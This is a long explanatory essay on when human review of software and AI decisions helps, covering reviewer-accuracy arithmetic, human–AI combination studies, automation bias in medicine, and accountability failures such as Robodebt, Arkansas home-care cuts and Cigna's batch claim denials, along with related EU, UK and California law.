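To show that chatbots displace human contact, researchers would have to record how often chatbot users ring, write to and meet others over many months, and compare them with people randomly assigned to go without one. Suppose Nadia rings her sister three evenings a week and starts confiding in a chatbot late at night. If she still makes all three calls, the chatbot has added support at an hour when nobody else was awake. If she makes only one, it has displaced two. Researchers would then need to find out whether Nadia is worse off,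 and whether her sister is, since she may have relied on the calls too. They would also need separate results for people who have nobody to ring, since they have little contact to displace.

Software might instead lead people back to others. ElliQ, a companion robot, prompts its users to contact loved ones, and Shi and colleagues suggest that chatbots could do the same when a conversation turns emotional. They did not test this, but one of their results suggests it could help. After five minutes with a human stranger, people rated human listeners 1.2 points less judgmental on a seven-point scale than they had expected. Fear of judgment was one of the main reasons people chose an AI, and someone who confides only in software won't learn that this fear is exaggerated.

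## Does a professional who checks the machine improve its decisions?

Professional review improves software's decisions only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, which becomes harder as the software gets better. In experiments, people working with an AI did better on average than people working alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Review works best when the reviewer is better at the task than the software, can check its output quickly, or knows something about the client that the software does not.

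Telling Nadia that software wrote her plan does not correct the wrong pension date in it. Her union could have a pensions specialist act as gatekeeper, reading every plan and changing it where necessary. This could correct some mistakes, but the specialist will also sometimes change a plan that was right.

### The arithmetic of review

Let p be the share of the software's decisions that are right. The reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong decisions and spoils a share f of the right ones. Then:

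accuracy after review = p + (1 − p)c − pf

Review adds (1 − p)c and subtracts pf, so it helps only if (1 − p)c is greater than pf. Suppose the specialist corrects half of the wrong plans (c = 0.5) and spoils one right plan in 20 (f = 0.05). For every 1,000 plans, the results with two versions of the software would be:

| Software's accuracy (p) | Wrong plans corrected | Right plans spoiled | Accuracy after review |
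|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 90.5% |
| 98% | 10 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 94.1% |

The specialist is equally skilled in both rows, but the better software leaves fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. With these values of c and f, review stops helping once the software's accuracy exceeds c ÷ (c + f), or about 91%. If the specialist spoiled only one right plan in 100, that threshold would rise to about 98%.

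The calculation assumes that every plan is either right or wrong, and that c and f stay the same when the software changes. But good software may make only mistakes that are hard to spot, which would lower c. A specialist who seldom finds anything wrong may also start to skim, which would lower both c and f. At the extreme, the psychologist in the Stockholm trial approved every AI draft unchanged, so the review had no effect on the quality of the replies.

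The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious. Suppose a wrong pension date costs a member £5,000 and a spoiled plan costs £500. With the 98% software, the specialist saves members £50,000 by correcting 10 plans but costs them £24,500 by spoiling 49 correct ones. Review is then worthwhile even though it leaves more plans wrong.

### Experts and statistical rules

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple statistical rules predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training. The rules did at least as well as the clinicians in nearly all of them. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies of health and behaviour and found that rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Rules were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%.

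One advantage of a rule is that it always gives the same answer to the same facts. An expert may weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next. An expert who adjusts a rule's answer can add useful knowledge, but also adds some of this inconsistency.

Meehl also described a case where the expert should overrule the formula. The formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema this week, as he usually does, but a clinician knows that he has just broken his leg. The clinician's prediction is better because the formula does not account for broken legs. Such cases are hard to recognise, however, and an expert who overrules the formula for every unusual detail will make its predictions worse more often than better.

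### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to what a gatekeeper does.

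People with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). An experiment that only compared professionals with and without an AI could therefore show an improvement even when the AI would have done better by itself.

The result depended on the task and on who was better at it:

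| Condition | Combination compared with the better of the person or the AI alone |
|---|---|
| The person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than the person | −0.54 |
| The task was to choose among fixed options | −0.27 |
| The task was to create something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (not reliably different from zero) |

In one of the experiments, the AI was 73% accurate on two different tasks. The first was spotting fake hotel reviews. People were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was 4 points worse than if they had accepted all its answers. The second was identifying birds in photographs. People were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either did separately.

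The hotel result shows needless override, the rejection of a machine's output when it was right. Each review is either fake or genuine, so overruling the AI always either corrected a wrong answer or replaced a right one with a wrong one. To lose 4 points overall, people must have overruled at least 5% of the AI's right answers. If they also corrected 30% of its wrong answers, they must have rejected about 17% of the right ones. In the bird task, people gained 17 points, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

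Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated their analysis with newer systems in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies and checking samples of the agents' work. The agents collected 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Generative AI has not removed this loss. The loss may not have grown either, since its intervals in the two analyses overlap.

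The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Only three experiments in the earlier analysis had divided the work in advance, too few to show a reliable benefit. The union could try this by having the software calculate the pension figures and the specialist ask members about their circumstances, instead of having both judge the whole plan. But Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these comparisons are between studies, which may differ in other ways.

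Matching the better of the person and the AI is also a demanding standard, because a service often does not know in advance which is better. Combining them protects it from choosing the worse one. For example, a website that relied on people alone to spot fake reviews would have been right 55% of the time, compared with 69% for people using the AI.

Reviewers may do better if they find out when they were wrong. In most of these experiments, participants judged about 30 cases in a single session and never learned the right answers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that participants were told the outcomes in only 10. People and AI together did better in those studies by about 0.34 standard deviations, although the interval just included zero.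 The difference was 0.60 where the AI also explained its answers. Without feedback, explanations were associated with worse results than the better of the person or the AI achieved alone, perhaps because people could not learn which explanations to believe.

None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so its benefit remains uncertain. The question still matters for the union because a pension mistake may not come to light for 20 years. A specialist could review thousands of plans without learning which changes were right.

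### Doctors and diagnosis

Medicine has some of the best recent evidence, because researchers can check a diagnosis against what the patient turned out to have. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents discuss a case and challenge one another's conclusions. The system started with a short description of the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests before giving a diagnosis. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). Generalist physicians were right 36% of the time with reference materials and 22% without them. On 325 cases of people admitted to hospital from an emergency department, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

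UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that the physicians worked individually and that the specialists and teams who usually handle such difficult cases did not take part. It also reports that the language model GPT-5, with only a short prompt, was right about 79% of the time on these cases, so most of the accuracy came from the model rather than the system built around it.

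The cases were also written simulations. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, the simulation could make up an answer when the patient's file did not contain one. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency cases corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, so the answers used for scoring needed human review too.

These results show how accurate the system and the physicians were separately, but not what would happen if physicians reviewed the system's diagnoses. The formula suggests that if reviewers changed one in ten of its right diagnoses to wrong ones, they would have to correct half of its wrong ones just to match the system's accuracy without review. Generalists who solve 36% of such cases alone seem unlikely to manage that, especially on the cases the software got wrong.

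Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work with their usual reference sources alone or with those sources and GPT-4, which they could use as they liked. Each had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. The cases were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have learned them in training. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

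The typical physician scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so physicians in both groups would have done much better by submitting its answers. The physicians may have written weaker prompts than the researchers did, or dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. Goh and colleagues did not test these explanations.

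The comparison also favoured GPT-4 because clinicians had already examined the patients and summarised the relevant facts. Goh and colleagues therefore warned against using such a model for diagnosis without a physician. Without a clinician's summary, relevant facts may be missing because a patient does not mention a symptom or does not know that it matters.

Later trials have been somewhat more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' decisions about patient care in one trial, and that benefits may be larger when physicians have training in AI or a structured way of working with it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists,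 presumably because the specialists had less to learn from it. The less experienced physicians gained much less when the model's output was biased.

### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output that one's own check would have shown to be wrong. It lowers c, the share of errors that a reviewer corrects, while needless overrides raise f.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions. They made the first ten correct, to win the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

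| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Approximate accuracy over the 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The second column of percentages is c, and f is 100% minus the first column. The suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. By the formula, the two less experienced groups did worse than if they had accepted every suggestion, and the very experienced group did about one percentage point better. The radiologists accepted most of the wrong suggestions and rejected about a fifth of the right ones.

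Software in clinical use is wrong much less than 30% of the time, and the ratings did not affect patients. Radiologists also often disagree about neighbouring categories on the rating scale, so some of the apparent spoiling may have been ordinary disagreement. The exact figures would not apply in a hospital, but the reviewer's experience would probably matter there too.

A reviewer can also rely too much on software that gives no warning. In a British study of ten breast-screening readers, which Sánchez also reviews, the readers typically caught 71% of certain cancers without AI, but only 39% when they used software that had missed those cancers. This is a clearer case of automation bias, because their unaided readings show what they could have found. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many software errors. But a pension plan with a wrong date and no warning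 could reassure a specialist in the same way.

People can accept wrong advice from a human just as readily. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same wrong advice, believing it came from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered to a similar extent. So replacing the software with a senior colleague would not protect a reviewer who tends to defer.

Training may not be enough to keep professionals from being misled by an AI's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult a language model's suggestions or ignore them. The researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions some physicians received for three of the six cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately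 than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether the course reduced the harm.

Working with software for a long time may also weaken the skills that a reviewer needs. Polish researchers compared colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, according to Sánchez. Other things, such as the mix of patients, may also have changed in those months. If using AI did weaken the doctors' skills, c depends on how often reviewers still do the task themselves, and the union's specialist might need to keep writing some plans from scratch.

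### Where review is worth having

Checking is most reliable when it is quick. The strongest evidence comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI, so finding more cancers did not mean missing others. The trial shows that AI helped the radiologists, but it had no group screened by software alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added.

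Sánchez suggests that AI helps in screening because it marks a spot on an image, which a radiologist can inspect quickly. A diagnosis in fluent prose is harder to check because that takes much the same reasoning as making it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the union's software should show each pension date next to the document it came from, so that the specialist can compare the two without redoing the whole plan.

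A reviewer also helps when they know a fact that the software lacks. Suppose Nadia's employer is about to offer generous redundancy payments, and the union's staff have heard about it. The programme has no field for this and advises her to resign in March. A specialist who knows about the payments can save her a large sum by telling her to wait, even if the programme is usually accurate. But a specialist who reads only the finished plan, without speaking to Nadia, will miss facts that only she could have told them, such as her intention to move in with her sister.

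Better software can collect some of these facts itself. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that helps patients prepare for a doctor's appointment. The structured version asked about their health and reasons for the visit, then helped them list questions. A control group talked to the same model with minimal instructions. Clinicians judged the preparation comprehensive in 67% of the structured conversations they reviewed and 51% of the control ones. In surveys, 74% of patients who used the structured chatbot felt prepared, compared with 57% of the control group. Patients returned surveys for only about half of the conversations, and those who found the chatbot useful may have been more willing to answer.

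Clinicians' and patients' ratings of the same conversation were not significantly related. A professional therefore cannot assume that a conversation they approve of gave the client what they needed, or that they would approve of one the client rated highly. Tan and colleagues designed the chatbot to prepare people for a clinician, not to replace one, so the patient still had someone to ask.

Some decisions depend on what the client values. Nadia could take the lower salary and have more time with her family, or stay and retire with a larger pension. The formula does not apply to this choice, because neither answer is wrong until Nadia has said what matters to her. A specialist who changes the plan to suit their own taste for security is not correcting an error. The specialist can help by asking whether the plan reflects her priorities, as software also can, and by explaining what she would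 give up with each option.

The formula also undervalues review when software repeats the same mistake. It counts each correction once, but a reviewer who notices a faulty rule can get it fixed for everyone. Suppose the programme has the wrong retirement age for a pension scheme with 400 members, and the specialist has an even chance of spotting the error in each plan. The chance of missing it in all of the first five is about 3%. If the specialist then reports the error and someone corrects the programme, about 395 other members get the right date. This works only if the specialist knows the scheme's rules, because one who believes the same wrong age will approve all 400 plans.

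People who look at one case at a time cannot see some errors that repeat across cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked the program against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors and nurses had responded to the alerts one patient at a time, so they had no way to see the overall pattern.

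Another program, which selected patients for extra care, used past spending on a patient as a measure of illness. American hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program selected too few Black patients. Researchers discovered this by comparing the records of almost 50,000 people. In their simulation, a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor who reviewed the selections one at a time would have seen plausible scores and could easily have approved them all.

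The union's specialist could therefore be more useful studying a random sample of plans closely, with the members' documents and a phone call to each member, than skimming every plan. The sample would show how often the software is wrong and whether its mistakes follow a pattern. To learn whether reading every plan is also worthwhile, the union could mix some plans with known mistakes and some known to be right into the specialist's ordinary work, and count how many of each the specialist changes.

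## What happens when no one answers for an automated decision?

When no one answers for an automated decision, the people it affects have to notice the errors, prove them and find someone able to correct them. This happened with welfare debts in Australia, home care in Arkansas and health claims at the American insurer Cigna. A person in the process gave little protection when that person could not see the facts or change the result.

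### Accuracy and accountability

The pensions specialist can check a sample of plans and tell Nadia's union how accurate its software is. But Nadia's plan has the wrong pension date, and she also needs someone who is accountable for that mistake. She may not have such a person even if the software is very accurate.

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year about benefits. If its software is right 99% of the time and nobody can appeal, 1,000 people are left with a wrong decision. Staff who are right only 95% of the time make 5,000 mistakes, but if 85% of those are corrected after a complaint, only 750 people are left with a wrong decision. The other 4,250 have to complain and wait for the correction.

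An investigator can find that a system lacks accountability without knowing how accurate it is. On 26 October 2026, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on an algorithm that sets funding for older people's home care. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct, but found that the health department had run the system unreasonably. Assessors could not change a result they thought was wrong, and the public could not tell how the answers in an assessment produced a result.

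### Robodebt

Some Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers report earnings to the tax office by the year. For years the Department of Human Services compared the two sets of figures, and its compliance officers investigated the 20,000 or so most suspicious files each year. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply payment details. The department could claim a debt only after this process.

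In 2015 the government approved a cheaper method, later known as Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview. The new process worked like this:

1. Software compared the employer's figure for the year with the income the person had declared.
2. If the two differed, the department wrote to the person and asked for an explanation online.
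3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period, often a whole year.
4. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid, the department claimed the difference as a debt, usually with a 10% penalty. It could recover the money from benefits or tax refunds, or send debt collectors.

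Suppose a man has no work from July to December and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits. From January to June he earns A$1,000 a fortnight and claims nothing, so he has received what he was due. The software spreads his A$13,000 over 26 fortnights and treats him as having earned A$500 in each one. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, he appears to have been overpaid by A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights without work. That makes a debt of A$2,600, or A$2,860 with the penalty. A compliance officer could have avoided this by asking him when he had worked.

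Under the new process, the man had to prove that he owed nothing. The department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months, but the letters could ask about income from five years earlier. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would reply online. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. Even so, by late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online process.

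Some staff were still involved, but with less power to correct mistakes. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes a whistle-blower's claim that officers could not check the software's results against evidence that people or their employers had already supplied. The government dismissed the account as incorrect, but the commission noted that the department had needed to add a manual check, which tacitly confirmed some of the staff's concerns.

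The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The commission knew of people who had died by suicide after the department claimed debts from them. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's conclusion that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

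The department had several warnings. In 2014, government lawyers pointed out that the law required actual fortnightly income. From December 2016, newspapers reported wrong debts. A tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions cancelled some debts because income averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

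In 2019, two people took their cases to the Federal Court. The department recalculated the first person's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before the court could rule on averaging. In the second case, the government settled and the court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November, almost three years after the first newspaper reports.

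Few officials have faced formal consequences. The Robodebt commission referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption commission, according to *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* in Independent Australia. The anti-corruption commission judged two of them corrupt and no prosecution followed, according to *Australia's anti-corruption commissions have gone too far*, an opinion article in Online Opinion.

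### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for help with tasks such as dressing and bathing so that elderly and disabled people can live at home. Until 2016, nurses decided how many hours each person needed. The state then switched to an algorithm that set the hours from each person's answers in an assessment. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the federal agency that helps pay for the care had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool.

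There was a good argument for replacing the nurses' judgment with an algorithm, since two nurses can give different hours of care to people with the same needs, and simple rules often predict at least as well as experts. But the nurses could consider facts that the assessment left out and explain how they chose the number of hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices* reports that the head of the responsible division and senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm.

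Many people lost much of their care. In Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), people with severe physical disabilities alleged that their hours had fallen by 43% on average, which would be about 17 hours for someone who had 40 a week. Most of the roughly 100 people who had gone to Legal Aid, which provides lawyers for people on low incomes, had previously received at least 40 hours and lost 20% to 60% of them. They were not a representative sample, and other people gained hours under the new system, so an average for the whole programme could have hidden their losses.

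The lawsuits also uncovered an error that the department had not noticed. In 2018 the journalist Colin Lecher reported in The Verge that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy and miscalculated hours for hundreds of people, mostly giving them too few. The nurses who saw them had no access to the code, and the people themselves knew only that their hours had changed.

The courts acted mainly because the state had not properly told people what it was doing. In November 2016, a federal judge found that the department had given inadequate notice of the change, and the ruling protected more than 7,000 people, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016). In May 2018, a state judge barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule, according to Associated Press (2018). The following week, the judge held the department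 in contempt of court for disobeying, according to Davis, in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. None of these rulings decided how many hours anyone should receive. The clients could challenge the state's failure to explain and consult without first proving that the algorithm was inaccurate.

The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports that the federal agency refused to let the state return to nurses' discretion, which it called subjective. Arkansas could have asked to keep the algorithm's figure as a starting point and let nurses depart from it if they gave written reasons. That would have kept most of the algorithm's consistency and let a person respond to unusual cases, though the federal agency might have rejected this too.

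In 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a later lawsuit over reduced and terminated services in the programme, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023).

### Doctors who sign in batches

In many American states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, were signing such rejections without opening patients' files.

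At Cigna, a nurse normally screened a claim before a company doctor reviewed it. According to former executives, a rejection could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna used to pay cheaper claims without a review. More than a decade ago, it listed the tests and treatments it would accept for each illness. Software flagged claims that did not match the list, and doctors rejected them in batches with an electronic signature. Internal documents showed that they rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

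Before this system, the cost of human review protected patients with small claims, because checking a claim cost more than paying it. Once rejecting a claim cost almost nothing, insurers could save money by rejecting small ones too. In 2014, for example, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to reject about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim, and it went ahead.

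One patient, a doctor named Nick van Terheyden, received a $350 bill for a blood test after Cigna called it medically unnecessary. The test had found a vitamin D deficiency. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the rejection because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his records and decided the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. The wider practice came to light through internal records and former employees.

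Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so they do not stop anyone from receiving care. That does distinguish them from the Arkansas cuts, but the patient can still be left with the bill. Ron Howrigon, a former executive, questioned the faster-payment explanation, since Cigna had been paying these claims before.

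### How a nominal reviewer can make things worse

Adding a person who has no real influence can be worse than adding nobody. One reason, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), is that the person nearest the controls of an automated system can absorb the blame. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

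One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane themselves. Much of the public blame fell on the pilots, although the design of the automation had left them with little practice at doing this.

The assessors in Australia's home-care system are in a similar position. They interview older people and record their needs, but cannot change the funding that follows. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a complaint from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of 10 to 11 months. Families in this situation may well blame the assessor, the only person they have met, for the result. The Cigna doctors fit the idea less well because they signed the rejections themselves and could presumably have objected, though the company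 designed the process and tracked how many claims each doctor handled.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. It argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask, partly because they accept wrong outputs and reject right ones. Such a requirement can therefore reassure the public about a faulty algorithm without making it safer. At Cigna, a doctor's signature made an automated rejection look like a medical judgement. Without a doctor's name on the rejections, regulators could have seen at once that no doctor was involved.

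Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to show that it is suitable and that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve their justification. This puts the burden on the agency instead of on one reviewer. But institutions can also review in name only. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined Robodebt in 2017, the two departments involved misled the office and concealed information. The Ombudsman's report accepted that the system calculated debts accurately, and ministers cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

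### What a right to object can achieve

The reply to Elish and Green is that even an imperfect right to human review gives people a way to object. Australia's home-care algorithm provides some evidence. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that people made 989 requests for review between November 2025, when the algorithm became compulsory, and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of the 2024–25 financial year. Of the 606 requests the department had finished with, reviewers upheld the original decision in 92 and changed or cancelled it in 132. The others included 215 that people withdrew and 102 that had no legal standing.

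Reviewers therefore changed the decision in 59% of the cases that reached one of these two outcomes. This does not mean the algorithm was wrong 59% of the time, since people with the strongest cases are the most likely to complain. But the review was well worth having for those 132 people, because moving up one level of funding is worth between about A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*.

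Most people who could object to a decision never do. Australia completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. At that pace, it would have completed about 117,000 in the seven months to early June, so fewer than one person in 100 asked for a review. Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a rejection from its list, so at least 95% of rejections would stand, whether or not they were right.

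ProPublica reported that a congressional committee later pointed to a different group of Cigna's decisions, in which about 80% of the rejections were overturned. If appeals against the list succeeded at that rate, 4 in every 100 rejections would be reversed. An organisation could therefore offer a fair appeal and still gain from rejecting valid claims.

A right to object does the most good when one person's case can change the rule for everyone. Tribunal members were right about averaging when they cancelled individual Robodebt debts, but their decisions did not help hundreds of thousands of other people. The second Federal Court case helped to end the practice. In Arkansas, a few clients with lawyers obtained orders that covered thousands. The people who brought these court cases could not have raised the wider problem there without a right to challenge the decisions made about them.

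The commission recommended a clear path to review for people affected by automated decisions, plain-language explanations, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could check them. It also recommended that the government consider a body to audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. Three years later, the Ombudsman found that the health department had not complied with either of these two recommendations.

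People also have to know that a decision was automated before they can object on that ground. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* reviewed the websites of 23 Australian agencies. Four (17%) disclosed that they used automated decisions, and another 9% appeared to use them without saying so. A bill introduced in September 2026 would require agencies to tell people about an automated decision, explain the basis for it and guarantee a right to review, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026). It was still before the House of Representatives in early November.

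### The law on human review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to avoid decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

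The word "solely" could create a loophole, because an organisation might escape the rule by having someone click "approve". In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. So having a person make the final decision does not take the process outside Article 22 if the score largely determines the result.

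The EU's AI Act adds duties for organisations that build and use high-risk systems, including many that decide on public benefits, credit or health insurance. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice when they are relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for such systems. Article 14 covers the design of the system, so it does not itself entitle an affected person to demand a review.

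The United Kingdom has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make significant automated decisions on most lawful grounds, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The relevant rules took effect in February 2026. People must still be able to learn about the decision, comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so a token approval should not count as involvement. Courts and regulators will have to decide how much involvement is meaningful.

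California's rule comes closest to addressing the practice in the Cigna case. Since January 2025, health insurers in the state may use software to help review claims, but only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may reject care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, so signing a batch of rejections without opening the files would not comply. According to The Hospitalist, the plaintiffs in the class action over Cigna's system rely on an older California requirement that reviews be thorough, fair and objective.

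All these rules concern decisions that an organisation makes about someone. Nadia's union only advises her, and she decides for herself when to resign. If the wrong pension date costs her money, she would probably have to rely on the union's complaints process or an ordinary claim for negligence.

### What a real reviewer needs

A reviewer can correct a wrong decision only if they can find the error, have time to look for it and are able to change the decision. The person affected also needs to know the reasons for the decision, because they may be the only one who can see which fact is wrong.

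| What a reviewer needs | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| Information about the person | Cigna's doctors reportedly never saw the patient's file |
| Time | One Cigna doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months |
| Authority to reverse the result | Australian assessors could not change home-care funding they thought was wrong |
| A duty to give reasons | Robodebt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt |

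Time is the easiest of the four to check from outside. Reviewing 121,000 claims would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but more than 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, at five minutes each. A regulator who knows the number of cases and reviewers could therefore show that a review is nominal without examining any claims.

Giving officials discretion in law is not enough if the software does not let them use it. In 2022, Australia changed its law to let officials decide whether to cancel a jobseeker's payments. According to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, the department in charge did not update its system, which went on cancelling payments automatically. Officials therefore had no step at which to use their discretion. Information Age reports that it took more than two years to pause the cancellations and that about 1,000 people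 lost benefits unlawfully.

Letting reviewers change the software's inputs is a weak substitute for letting them change its result. The Australian government has added an escalation route for complex home-care cases, but Liao reports that assessors can change only the inputs and that the algorithm still sets the funding. An assessor who is sure that a person needs more help might have to enter answers that are not quite true, which would hide the algorithm's mistake from anyone who later studied the records. The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let officials openly replace a clinically inappropriate result.

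Requiring reviewers to give reasons also helps to control them. The main argument against discretion, in both Arkansas and Australia, is that different people will decide similar cases differently. If reviewers must write down why they departed from the software's result, a supervisor can compare their decisions and overrule arbitrary ones. The supervisor can also see whether many reviewers are correcting the same error, in which case the organisation should change the software and reopen the cases of people who never complained.

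## When should software hand over to a person?

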